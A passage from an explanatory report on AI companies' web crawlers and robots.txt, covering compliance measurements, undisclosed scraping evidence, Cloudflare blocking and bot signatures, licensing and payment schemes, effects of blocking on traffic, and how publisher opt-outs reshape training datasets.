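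Meta's documentation calls its user-triggered agent Meta-ExternalFetcher, but Liu and colleagues never saw that name. Meta's assistant visited sites as FacebookExternalHit or Meta-ExternalAgent. Meta also used those names when collecting training data, so a site owner could not tell from the log whether a visit was for the assistant or for training.

### Is a user's request crawling?

OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person initiated the request. Perplexity says Perplexity-User generally ignores robots.txt for the same reason, and Google takes a similar position on its user-triggered fetchers. On this view, the agent resembles a browser such as Chrome, which is not expected to check robots.txt before opening a page that a user requested. Liu and colleagues note that the robots.txt standard does not clearly settle whether it applies to these agents.

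Publishers answer, among other things, that the user often asks only a question and the assistant decides which pages to open. PPC Land describes a page fetcher this way. A person who types "when does the flood barrier open?" has not asked for the newspaper's article and may never learn that the assistant read it.

Publishers also object that AI assistants, unlike browsers, usually don't bring them readers. European publishers received one human visit from an AI app for every 179 visits by AI bots, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. The ratio of bot visits to human visits rose from 150 to 1 in the first quarter of 2026 to 227 to 1 in the second.

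The comparison with a browser is most convincing when someone pastes the article's address into the chat. It is weaker when the assistant searches, opens six pages and writes an answer from them, because a search engine's crawler works much more like that. A company could follow robots.txt only in the second case, or apply it to user-triggered fetches generally, as Anthropic's policy does.

The disagreement affects how people count violations. TollBit, a company that measures bot traffic for publishers, counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator's documentation says. This is a fair way to measure whether sites get what they ask for, but it poorly reflects whether companies keep their promises, because OpenAI has promised nothing about ChatGPT-User since December 2025.

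PPC Land reports that the advertising trade body IAB Australia issued guidance on crawlers in July 2026 and concluded that robots.txt is not a reliable way to control live agents.

### TollBit's quarterly figures

TollBit's *State of the Bots* has the longest-running industry figures on compliance. TollBit has a commercial interest in these figures because it offers publishers a paywall for bots and offers AI companies licensed access to pages, and both products become more attractive if robots.txt fails. But the company also sees traffic on thousands of real sites, which the academic tests cannot match.

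| Period | What TollBit measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | Share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt | 3.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | The same | 13.26% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | The same | 30% |
| First half of 2026 | Share of identified AI page fetchers that reached disallowed pages on European sites | About 15% |

The first two figures come from TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* and the third from Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. The fourth covers only page fetchers in Europe, so the drop from 30% to 15% does not mean that compliance improved.

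The earlier rise doesn't prove that crawlers became less compliant, either. Suppose a bot ignores robots.txt completely and spreads its requests evenly over 100 sites. If 10 of those sites disallow it, 10% of its requests are bypasses. If another 20 sites add the rule, the figure rises to 30%, although the bot's behavior hasn't changed. Many sites did add such rules in this period, and that alone would have pushed TollBit's percentage up.

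According to Digiday, TollBit saw training crawls fall by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while fetches by retrieval bots rose by about 33% and visits by AI search indexers by about 59%. If retrieval bots disregard the file more often than training crawlers do, as the tests above suggest, the overall bypass rate will rise as retrieval bots make up more of the traffic.

The figures for single agents are easier to interpret. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 42% of ChatGPT-User's fetches were from sites that had explicitly blocked it. Until December 9, OpenAI stated in its documentation that the agent followed robots.txt. The agent's noncompliance in the March 2025 test was therefore probably not an isolated case.

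TollBit also counted the sites where each bot opened disallowed pages in the first half of 2026. Search Engine Journal reports that in Europe, ChatGPT-User did this on nearly half of the sites that named it in robots.txt. The share was similar for Youbot and Bytespider, but ChatGPT-User did it on the most sites. This measure avoids the problem with the percentages in the table because it leaves out sites that had no rule for the bot. But it counts a site with one stray request the same as a site with thousands.

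A low count of violations can also be misleading, because a bot that few sites disallow has few chances to break a rule. PPC Land writes that such a count "may only establish obscurity". Only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America, and the figures for Perplexity-User are 13% and 26%. These rates don't measure how often the agents comply.

TollBit also reports that bots ignored the median European site's instructions nearly three times as often as the median North American site's. Its sample had 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. Digiday asked Cloudflare and DataDome whether they saw a regional difference. Neither found the same gap, but they compared the amount of bot traffic, not its compliance with sites' instructions. Grzegorz Piechota, a researcher at the news media association INMA, suggested that TollBit's mix of customers might explain some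 of its results.

### Why 0.15% says little

ScalePost, a company that works on visibility in AI products, tracked more than 50 publisher properties for 30 days in autumn 2026. Abu-Fadel reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to them, of which only 0.15% were for robots.txt. That low share does not by itself show that the crawlers rarely check the rules.

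A crawler can apply one stored copy of robots.txt to a whole day's requests, as Rijo explains. The share of its requests that are for robots.txt therefore doesn't measure compliance. A crawler that read the file each morning and then fetched 10,000 permitted pages would comply perfectly, though only about 0.01% of its requests would be for robots.txt. Another crawler could read the file before every page and ignore it each time, in which case half its requests would be for robots.txt despite its complete noncompliance.

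ScalePost's total is fairly high. 0.15% of a billion is 1.5 million requests for robots.txt. Over 30 days, that is 1,000 a day for each of 50 properties, or 500 a day if there were 100. Even allowing for companies with several crawlers and publishers with several subdomains, the four companies together seem to read robots.txt often enough, though a particular crawler could still never read it. To measure compliance, ScalePost would have to report how many of the other 99.85% of requests were for disallowed pages.

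### Scrapers without a declared name

These percentages cover only bots that identify themselves. In late 2024, TollBit estimated that unidentified bots scraped each site almost as much as identified AI bots did on average. Site owners usually cannot trace this traffic to a company, so accusations of hidden crawling are hard to prove or refute.

Perplexity has faced the best-known accusations. TollBit noticed that Perplexity kept sending readers to sites that had blocked it, and inferred that the company was still secretly scraping them. In August 2025, TechCrunch reported an accusation that Perplexity had scraped sites that explicitly blocked AI scraping.

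Perplexity says that robots.txt does not bind its user-triggered agent, Perplexity-User, because a person asked for the page. That would explain visits by Perplexity-User to sites that disallow it, but not any visits Perplexity may have made under a browser's name.

TollBit's inference has a weakness, because an assistant can link to a page it has never visited. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a way to trace where a chatbot's material comes from. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies, and gave each visiting scraper slightly different details. One scraper might read that an artist came from one town, and the next might read a different town. When they then asked chatbots about the artist, the town in the answer showed which scraper had supplied the page.

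The researchers found details in Perplexity's answers that they had served to PerplexityBot, and others that they had served only to Googlebot. The Googlebot visits came from Google's network, so the researchers concluded that Perplexity was probably drawing on Google's search results. Perplexity had not disclosed this. By using Google's results, Perplexity could refer readers to a site that blocks all its crawlers without fetching anything from that site. Reddit has gone to court over the separate question of whether Perplexity may take material from Google's results.

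The experiment also found scraping under browsers' names. Seiden and colleagues tested 22 chatbots and traced the sources of 18. Six of the 18, including xAI's Grok, Baidu's ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen, returned details that had been given to visitors identifying themselves as ordinary browsers. Moonshot AI's Kimi returned details given under a series of browser names, and the researchers suspect that it switches names to avoid detection.

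This evidence is stronger than TollBit's because it connects a particular visit with a particular answer, but it does not reveal a company's motive. TollBit points out that an AI browser that a person is using also looks like Chrome in a site's logs. The sites had no robots.txt in this part of the experiment, so none of these visits broke a rule.

### Refused sites in AI answers

Publishers often suspect a violation when an assistant cites a site that has refused retrieval. Seiden and colleagues tested what happens to answers after a refusal. They left all 20 sites open for two months, then took ten offline and gave the other ten a robots.txt file that disallowed every crawler. One and two weeks later, they asked the chatbots about the sites again.

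Twelve of the 18 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, still returned content from both groups. The table shows how many identifying details appeared across all the chatbots' answers combined, after the researchers discarded ambiguous matches.

| When they asked | Ten sites taken offline | Ten sites closed by robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| After one week | 461 | 739 |
| After two weeks | 280 | 652 |
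| One week after reopening | 618 | 793 |
| Two weeks after reopening | 707 | 790 |

After two weeks of a complete refusal in robots.txt, the count was only about 17% lower than it was two weeks after the sites reopened. Taking the sites offline lowered it by about 60%, but even then much of the content remained available to the chatbots. The two groups contained different sites, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

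This does not show that 12 companies broke the rule, because an assistant can answer from a page that its own crawler stored before the refusal, or from the index of a search engine that did the same. Claude's answers, for instance, contained details that the sites had given to the search engine Brave. Robots.txt covers only the fetching of pages, not the deletion of stored copies, so a company can follow the file exactly and still cite the site from an old copy.

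The sites taken offline are clearer evidence of this. Nobody could have fetched them during those two weeks, so everything the chatbots said about them had to come from stored material.

Some services did react. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai stopped returning content from both groups within a week and resumed within a week of their reopening. Perplexity still returned content from the disallowed sites after one week but not after two. Assistants can evidently respond to a refusal within days, or at least stop showing a page that has become unavailable.

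Seiden and colleagues did not test sites that refused crawlers from the start. Such a test would give better evidence of compliance, because an assistant could not be using a copy fetched before the refusal. The newspaper could run a similar test by publishing an article with a few distinctive invented details in a directory that already disallows retrieval. If an assistant repeated those details, they must have come from a fetch after the refusal, by its own crawler or someone else's, or from a copy of the article elsewhere.

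Cui and colleagues tried to detect live retrieval without access to logs. In May 2024 they asked ChatGPT about current rankings and prices on five sites that disallowed ChatGPT-User, including Billboard, Rotten Tomatoes and Amazon. ChatGPT correctly answered between 36% and 60% of the 20 questions about each site, and they concluded that ChatGPT-User had fetched the pages. This is plausible for the price of a security camera at a specialist shop, where ChatGPT scored 60% and the assistants from Cohere and You.com scored zero. It is less certain for a music chart, which other websites repeat within hours. The researchers did not observe the requests, and a search index could have supplied some of the answers.

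An assistant can also take the opening date from a syndicated copy of the flood-barrier article, and it may mention the original newspaper because the copy does. PPC Land cites a separate analysis in which blocking AI crawlers did not reliably remove sites from AI citations. Given all these routes, that result would be expected even if every crawler complied.

### After a permitted fetch

A server log records that a crawler fetched a page but not how the company used it, so it cannot show whether OpenAI trained on a page that OAI-SearchBot fetched. Companies say they do not train directly on pages their search crawlers fetch from sites that have refused training, but a site owner "cannot enforce nor verify this claim", according to Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also describe an indirect route, in which an assistant fetches a page and shows part of it to a user, and the company later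 trains a model on the conversation.

Liu and colleagues also could not test Google-Extended or Applebot-Extended, because these tokens have no crawler whose requests would appear in logs. The shared training token will have the same problem, because a company that honours it may send exactly the same requests as one that ignores it. The compliance studies so far therefore measure whether crawlers obey rules about fetching, and do not cover the newest signals, which are about how content is used.

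Some researchers look for traces of training in a model's output instead. Cui and colleagues took 1,796 sentences from sites that disallowed the relevant companies' bots. For each one, they gave several models the preceding sentence and asked for the next. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro came close to the original in 112 cases, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in 95 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in 65. The models had probably seen at least some of this text in training.

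This does not show that anyone ignored a refusal. The sentences dated from before May 10, 2023, and OpenAI did not announce GPTBot until that August, so a developer could have collected them before sites had any such crawler name to disallow. The prompt for these commercial models also listed words from the missing sentence that the answer had to include, which makes a close match by chance more likely. Cui and colleagues note that the text could have come through a licensing deal or a third-party dataset. To rule out these explanations, an investigator would need the developer's record of when it obtained each page, from whom and under what permission.

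## Blocking, identifying and charging crawlers

A site can stop a crawler that ignores robots.txt by refusing to send it the page. It can also require crawlers to prove who runs them, or charge them for access. These measures take effect when the crawler requests a page, so they don't control what a company does with the copy afterwards.

### Blocking at the network

The regional newspaper's server, or a delivery network in front of it such as Cloudflare's, can check each request before responding. If a request matches a rule against GPTBot, the server or network returns an error instead of the article.

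The server cannot determine what a request is for. When Googlebot requests the flood-barrier article, the newspaper must either send it for every use or withhold it and lose the search listing. Google supplies roughly 88% of referral traffic, according to *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), so few publishers block Googlebot. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked search crawlers such as Googlebot between July 2025 and January 2026.

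Blocking works better against companies with separate crawlers, but the site still needs a matching rule in robots.txt. Suppose the newspaper blocks GPTBot at its firewall but forgets to disallow it in robots.txt. OAI-SearchBot can still fetch the article, and the file contains no rule against OpenAI training on that copy. According to Lee's *Say it once*, a Cloudflare announcement from August 2026, some crawlers also treat a mismatch between robots.txt and the firewall as a reason to disregard the site's preferences.

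Cloudflare tried in 2026 to make blocking more precise. In July, Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* divided AI crawlers into three main classes: Search, Training and Agent (automated visits on a person's behalf). From September 15, Cloudflare would apply the strictest relevant rule to any crawler in more than one class, so a site that blocked training would also block Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot.

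Cloudflare changed the plan before that date. Under the new version, a crawler that combines search and training can keep its access to sites that disallow training if its operator meets four conditions:

- It respects a refusal of training in robots.txt.
- It lets sites opt out of AI summaries.
- It shows site owners which pages it made available for training, and how their pages performed in search.
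- It can show publicly that refusing training does not hurt a site's ordinary search results.

Blaze Commerce's *What changed in Cloudflare on September 15, 2026*, a guide for online shops, describes the resulting settings.

| Setting for Training | GPTBot and ClaudeBot | Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Refused | Admitted for search |
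| Block | Refused | Refused |

Under the middle setting, Cloudflare lets Googlebot in but writes a refusal of training into robots.txt. The newspaper still relies on Google not to train on what it fetched, though the threat of a block backs up the refusal. That threat is considerable because more than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare. Publishers would learn the most from the third condition, but in August PPC Land found no major operator that reported page by page what it took for training.

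In September, Cloudflare introduced an "Accountable" designation in a model it shares with Apple, Google and Microsoft (Cloudflare, *Have it both ways*, 2026). At that point, Google and Apple honoured training opt-outs, but Bing's support for robots.txt was still pending (Southern, *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, 2026). Microsoft has since promised to start that support on February 1, 2027.

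### Proving who sent a request

Firewall rules based on crawler names are easy to evade, and checking network addresses helps only where companies publish them. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is developing a more reliable check, described in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. The group adopted their draft on September 1, 2026, so its details may still change.

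The method uses a pair of keys. The crawler's operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check a signature made with the private key.

1. The operator publishes its public key in a directory at a fixed location on its own website.
2. The crawler signs parts of each request with the private key. It adds the signature and a header called Signature-Agent, which shows where to find the directory.
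3. The newspaper's server fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid and has not expired, the server applies the newspaper's rule for that operator. Otherwise it treats the visitor as unidentified.

A scraper without Google's private key can copy Googlebot's name but cannot produce a valid signature. It could try to reuse a signature it has intercepted, which is why signatures expire and can contain a number that the server accepts only once.

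A valid signature proves that the sender controls a key published on a particular website, but not that the sender is trustworthy. A scraping company can register a new domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. The signature also does not show what the crawler's operator will use the pages for. A companion proposal, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), lets an operator publish a description of its crawler, including its purpose and expected request rate. The operator writes this description itself, and the signature remains valid even if the operator declares "search" and later trains on the pages.

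Identification still makes it easier to hold an operator to its promises, because the operator can't blame an impostor for a signed request. Cloudflare now continuously checks whether its verified bots obey robots.txt and respond properly when a server tells them to slow down (*Continuous accountability for Verified bots*, 2026). These checks cover only behaviour that a site can observe, which doesn't include training.

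### Charging for each crawl

Once a site can identify a crawler, it can charge it for access. Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl system, in private beta since July 2025, uses the little-used web response code 402 ("Payment Required"). A crawler that requests the flood-barrier article without offering to pay receives this code and a price. It receives the article once it sends a request that includes an agreement to pay. Cloudflare handles the sale as merchant of record.

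A year later, Cloudflare began to move away from this model. Its *Making AI search smarter* argued that crawling is a poor measure of value, because a company might fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Under the replacement, Pay Per Use, AI companies bring their own payment models to Cloudflare's customers. The two partners Cloudflare named, Ceramic.ai and You.com, are search companies much smaller than Google. According to PPC Land, Ceramic pays participating publishers when their content appears in its results, and reports the queries and excerpts involved.

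Under Pay Per Use, publishers can be paid for retrieval each time their content appears. Training produces no appearances, so a publisher that wants money for it still needs to charge per download or sign a separate contract. Publishers can see crawls in their own logs, but they have to trust the buyer's count of appearances.

### Licence terms that crawlers can read

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched in September 2025 with support from publishers and platforms including Reddit, Yahoo and Medium, is a standard way for site owners to state their terms. The owner adds a line such as `License: https://example.com/license.xml` to robots.txt. The linked file lists the uses the owner permits, with separate terms for search, AI training and input to AI models. It also states what the owner wants in return, which may be attribution, a subscription, or a fee for each crawl or each AI answer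 that uses the content.

With RSL, publishers can express "cite this with attribution, but do not train on it" more directly than with a plain robots.txt file. But the licence file cannot collect a fee from a crawler that ignores it. No AI company had committed to paying under RSL when it launched, and its backers' support mainly shows that publishers want to be paid.

Chowdhury, an independent researcher, proposed terms.txt in September 2026 to combine stated terms with enforcement by the site's own server. The newspaper could adapt his example like this:

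```
Path: /news/
Unsigned: allow
Purpose: search   allow use=reference
Purpose: train-ai charge 0.002 USD/request
Purpose: archive  allow use=full
```

An AI company that wants to train on the flood-barrier article signs its request with Web Bot Auth and includes its purpose in the signed part. The server looks up the terms for that purpose, requests a payment of $0.002, verifies it and returns the article with a signed receipt. At that price, 10,000 articles would cost $20.

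The main difficulty is that a company can avoid paying by leaving out the signature. Ordinary browsers do not sign their requests, so a newspaper needs the line `Unsigned: allow` for any article that it wants the public to read freely. Chowdhury acknowledges that his system cannot force anyone to sign. Instead, he offers benefits, such as access to paid content, to crawlers that do. The system also cannot prevent a company from declaring "search" and training on the article later.

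So far terms.txt is a prototype, with no live deployment and no payments. In tests on a single machine, without internet delays, it added 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds to a signed request, so processing time is unlikely to be the obstacle to adoption. A bigger obstacle is that a site gains little until AI companies sign their requests, and those companies have little reason to sign until many sites demand it.

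### Who gets paid now

AI companies pay for content mostly through private contracts. Cloudflare counted more than 50 major licensing agreements in the year to July 2026, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Direct deals can bring a publisher up to $50 million a year but go mostly to the largest groups (Rijo, 2026, *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*). At $0.001 a page, the regional newspaper would need a million paid fetches to earn $1,000.

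These contracts can also affect which crawlers a site disallows in robots.txt. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that some news sites disallowed all but one of the popular AI crawlers, and allowed that one because of a licensing agreement.

Buyers are increasingly paying to use content in AI answers. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, sees training becoming a smaller part of them (The Media Copilot, 2026, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*). Pachal (2026) writes in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* that the large agreements also appear to be slowing down. Google has been quietly expanding a "pay-per-value" programme (Davies and Guaglione, 2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*). In November, Yahoo became the first company to buy a licence from the Internet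 Licensing Collective, which pays publishers for content used in AI search (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*).

A publisher may thus find it easier to sell retrieval than training, which gives it another reason to want separate permissions for the two.

### Does blocking reduce a site's traffic?

Publishers who refuse AI crawlers worry that fewer people will hear of them. Zhao and Berman (2025) tested this in the most detail in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, revised in April 2026. They followed 30 newspaper sites, about three-quarters of which disallowed an AI crawler in robots.txt at some point from mid-2023. They compared the change in weekly visits at each of these sites with the change at sites that had not yet disallowed one or never did. This method, difference-in-differences, removes trends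 that affect all the sites equally.

They measured visits with three commercial datasets. The table converts their estimates for the first six weeks to percentages.

| Data | Estimated change in visits | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −7.1% | −13.1% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

The Comscore figures come from a panel of human readers, so they suggest that the loss included human visits, not just bot visits, although only the SimilarWeb interval excludes zero.

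Sites chose whether to block crawlers, so something else, such as a paywall introduced in the same month, could have caused the drop in traffic. Zhao and Berman found that traffic at the blocking sites had not been diverging beforehand, that recent falls in traffic did not predict which sites would block, and that randomly chosen blocking dates produced effects centred near zero. These checks make another cause less likely, but they cannot rule out every change that coincided with a block.

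The speed of the drop is also hard to explain. A rule against a training crawler does not change existing models, so it should have little effect within six weeks. Zhao and Berman suggest that AI products mentioned sites that blocked crawlers less often, and that fewer readers then visited those sites directly. They did not observe those mentions, and they note that AI products sent few visitors to news sites at the time.

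The loss also became statistically insignificant after about 20 weeks, and the researchers found no clear loss outside the largest 50 sites. For sites ranked 101 to 500, they estimated a gain of 1.7%, with an interval from a 9% loss to a 14% gain. The regional newspaper therefore can't assume it would lose 7%. PPC Land cites a loss of 23.1% of monthly visits from the same research, but the main estimate in the revised paper is a loss of about 7% of weekly visits.

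The study counts the first rule against any AI crawler as a block, so it does not isolate the effect on a publisher of refusing training while allowing search. It also measures robots.txt rules from before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, and a network block today could have a different effect.

### Harm to archives, researchers and small search engines

Publishers argue that AI companies broke the old exchange in which sites allowed crawling in return for readers. According to Cloudflare figures cited by Chowdhury, in mid-2026 Google's crawlers fetched about five pages for each visitor Google sent to a site. The figure was about 190 for Perplexity, in the high hundreds for OpenAI and just under 2,000 for Anthropic. These ratios can overstate the imbalance because visits from apps often don't show where the reader came from. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the issue,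 since it sells tools for blocking crawlers. Still, the differences are too large for publishers to dismiss. In Cloudflare's July 2025 announcement, Condé Nast's chief executive, Roger Lynch, called blocking "a critical step toward creating a fair value exchange".

A publisher with no barrier to crawlers has little to sell to an AI company, which can take the articles for free. This is a reason to block the company's training crawler while the two sides negotiate. It is a much weaker reason to block a library's archive, which doesn't compete with the publisher for readers.

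Broad barriers often block both AI retrieval and AI training. Chowdhury cites an audit of 14,000 web domains by Longpre and colleagues, who warn that publishers trying to stop commercial training also shut out archives and researchers. *Web Crawler Restrictions* found that 9.5% of sites disallowed Common Crawl's CCBot.

By default, Cloudflare blocks bots it has not verified, so a new search engine has to establish its identity and good conduct with Cloudflare before it can crawl many of the sites behind its network. Lee and Becker recognise that mixed crawlers such as Googlebot give established search companies an advantage and give newcomers a reason to hide their identity. They also concede that a system based on trust may not work for people who need to stay anonymous.

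Blocking crawlers can also block some accessibility tools. Cloudflare puts automated accessibility checks in the same class as crawlers for search-engine optimisation, so a site that blocks that class could stop an audit of whether disabled people can use its pages. Screen readers that run in a person's own browser aren't affected. But if a blind reader asks an AI assistant to open the flood-barrier article and read it aloud, the visit falls into the Agent class, which Cloudflare's preset for ad-funded sites blocks on pages with advertising.

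A publisher can avoid much of this harm by blocking only the companies that ignore its refusals and making exceptions for archives and researchers it can identify. Web Bot Auth would make those exceptions safer, because a commercial scraper could not pose as a known library. But small research groups would have to set up keys and signatures, or remain among the unidentified visitors that publishers are most likely to block. The terms.txt proposal has separate purposes for archives and research, but a site would still have to decide which operators to believe.

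## How opt-outs change the content of training data

When a developer honours a site's opt-out from training, it leaves the site's pages out of its next dataset. Losing a single newspaper makes almost no difference to a dataset of trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The overall effect depends on how much text the sites that opt out supply in total, and on how they differ from the sites that remain.

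### Counting tokens instead of sites

The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits AI training data, made the first large measurement. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, examined three public datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, which all derive from Common Crawl's archive. They drew two samples of web domains:

- a "head" sample of the 2,000 domains that supply the most tokens to each dataset, or 3,950 domains once overlaps are removed
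- a random sample of 10,000 domains from the 10.1 million that appear in all three datasets

The study used monthly archived copies of each domain's robots.txt from January 2016 to April 2024. A domain counted as restricted if it completely barred at least one crawler run by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive.

They then weighted each domain by the number of tokens it supplies, so a newspaper with 10 million tokens counts a thousand times as much as a blog with 10,000. To estimate figures for the whole datasets, they combined the results for the head domains with an estimate for all other domains based on the random sample.

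| Tokens from restricted sites | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole datasets | About 1% | 5–7% |
| Head sample | Under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites in the head sample | 3% | Nearly 45% |

The head sample lost far more because large sites restrict crawlers more often. In April 2024, 26.5% of the head domains had a restrictive robots.txt, compared with 3.4% of the random sample. The overall loss is low because much of the text in each dataset comes from millions of small blogs, shops and company sites.

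These percentages overstate the loss for any one developer, because a site that refuses only OpenAI counts as restricted for everyone. In the head of C4, sites that refused OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the tokens, compared with 13.3% each for Anthropic and Common Crawl and 4.1% for Meta.

Longpre and colleagues also report that a much larger share of C4's tokens, about 45%, comes from sites whose terms of service restrict crawling or AI use. Most crawlers do not read such terms, so this figure is a better measure of what site owners want than of how much data datasets have lost.

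### How far refusals have spread since

In 2024 the same researchers forecast that robots.txt would restrict another 2 to 4% of all tokens by April 2025. The forecast seems to have been about right. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) filtered FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, using robots.txt files from January 2025. Removing the sites that had opted out cut the number of tokens by 8%. The comparison is loose because they used a different dataset and list of crawlers.

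The newest studies measure opt-outs by the share of sites that use them. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions*, 10.6% of the million most visited websites and 25.2% of the top thousand fully blocked GPTBot in September 2025. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Marcin Lawenda crawled 3.4 million sites in October 2026 and found opt-outs from AI training on only 0.70% of German sites and 3.82% of Czech ones, with Poland, Slovakia and Hungary in between.

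Most sites in a national domain are small, so Lawenda's low figures do not mean that opt-outs are declining. In all five countries, sites on a popularity ranking opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked sites. Of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31.3% opted out.

His figures are also probably too low, because he took his lists of domains largely from Common Crawl. A site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, rarely enters the archive and so rarely appears on these lists. Lawenda could check the size of this error for Slovakia, which publishes its full register of domains. In a random sample from the register, 4.30% of sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list.

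### Which sites refuse

News sites restrict AI crawlers the most. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of newspaper sites name at least one AI crawler in a Disallow rule, compared with 49% of publishing sites and 30% of retail sites. Zyte sells web-scraping services, and its count appears to include rules that cover only part of a site. Counting only full GPTBot blocks, *Web Crawler Restrictions* finds lower rates in a similar order: more than 14% for news and for entertainment, 9% for education and 4% for shopping.

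The most likely reason is money, since a newspaper loses income if people read an AI answer instead of its article, whereas a shop can still sell its goods. In the 2024 audit, 53.2% of the head domains carried advertising and 24.6% had a paywall, compared with 5.4% and 1.6% of the random sample.

News publishers also differ in how many AI crawlers they block. In IPTC's 2026 scan of about 500 publishers, half blocked none of the crawlers IPTC tracks, while a quarter blocked more than 20.

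**Language.** A software company's default settings can change how much text in a small language is available for AI training. Shoptet, an e-commerce platform, refuses AI training by default for the Czech and Slovak shops it hosts. That setting accounts for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 70% of the Slovak ones on Lawenda's lists. Archived copies suggest that Shoptet introduced it in a single release in August or September 2026. Without it, the Czech opt-out rate would be 0.84%, close to Germany's. Shop pages are often short, so the loss in tokens may be much smaller than the loss in sites.

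*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites by searching each site's robots.txt for the names of 63 AI crawlers and agents. The site ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses the accuracy and political leaning of news outlets.

| | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
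| Sites with a valid robots.txt | 3,179 | 493 |
| Of these, fully disallow at least one AI agent | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Average number of AI agents named | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| Fully disallowed at least one in September 2023 | 23% | 4.6% |

Popularity does not fully explain the gap between reputable and misinformation sites. The two groups behaved alike among roughly the 10,000 most visited sites but differed clearly among less visited ones.

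However, misinformation sites may be less open than their robots.txt files suggest. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested home pages under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked the requests. For public datasets, the most important comparison is for CCBot, which 48.3% of reputable sites and 3.1% of misinformation sites disallowed in May 2025. The researchers did not examine any training data, so they cannot say how much misinformation ends up in it.

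*Web Crawler Restrictions*, by Paul Bouchaud and Pedro Ramaciotti, compares text from 2020 and 2025 in FineWeb, the larger training dataset from which FineWeb-Edu comes. The share of tokens from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share from sites with a strongly partisan audience, on either side of American politics, rose from 27.7% to 31.0%.

Refusals are a plausible cause of the increase in partisan content. In September 2022, sites with partisan audiences and sites with politically mixed audiences blocked CCBot about equally often. Three years later, 18.5% of the mixed sites blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of the partisan ones. But sites also grow, close and change what they publish, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that refusals caused the increase. In their discussion, they also report much larger increases for partisan content, of 54.6%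 on the left and 43.5% on the right, over a differently defined period, so the direction of the change is better supported than its size.

### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 billion tokens, 100 billion of them from news sites, and opt-outs remove 5% of all tokens but 25% of news tokens.

| | Before | Removed | After | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 100 billion | 25 billion | 75 billion | 10% | 7.9% |
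| Everything else | 900 billion | 25 billion | 875 billion | 90% | 92.1% |
| Total | 1,000 billion | 50 billion | 950 billion | 100% | 100% |

News loses about a fifth of its share of the dataset, although the dataset shrinks by only a twentieth. The new share is the old one multiplied by 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79, however much news there was at the start.

Opt-outs can also change the mix of sources within news. Suppose that 90 billion of the news tokens came from reputable sites and 10 billion from misinformation sites, and that opt-outs remove 27% of the first group and 7% of the second. That leaves 65.7 billion tokens from reputable sites and 9.3 billion from misinformation sites. The misinformation sites' share of the news rises from 10% to 12.4%, while their share of the whole dataset barely changes, from 1% to 0.98%. The training data would contain about as much misinformation as before,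 but fewer reliable articles that contradict it.

A developer can bring news back to 10% by showing the model each remaining news article about 1.3 times on average. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest adjusting the sampling along these lines. But repeating articles cannot supply facts that appeared only in the missing ones. If only the regional newspaper reported why the flood barrier ran over budget, reweighting will not teach the model the reason.

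### Training models without the refused pages

To test whether opt-outs make models worse, Fan and colleagues at the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zürich trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their data included pages from sites that had opted out. They call the difference in performance the "data compliance gap".

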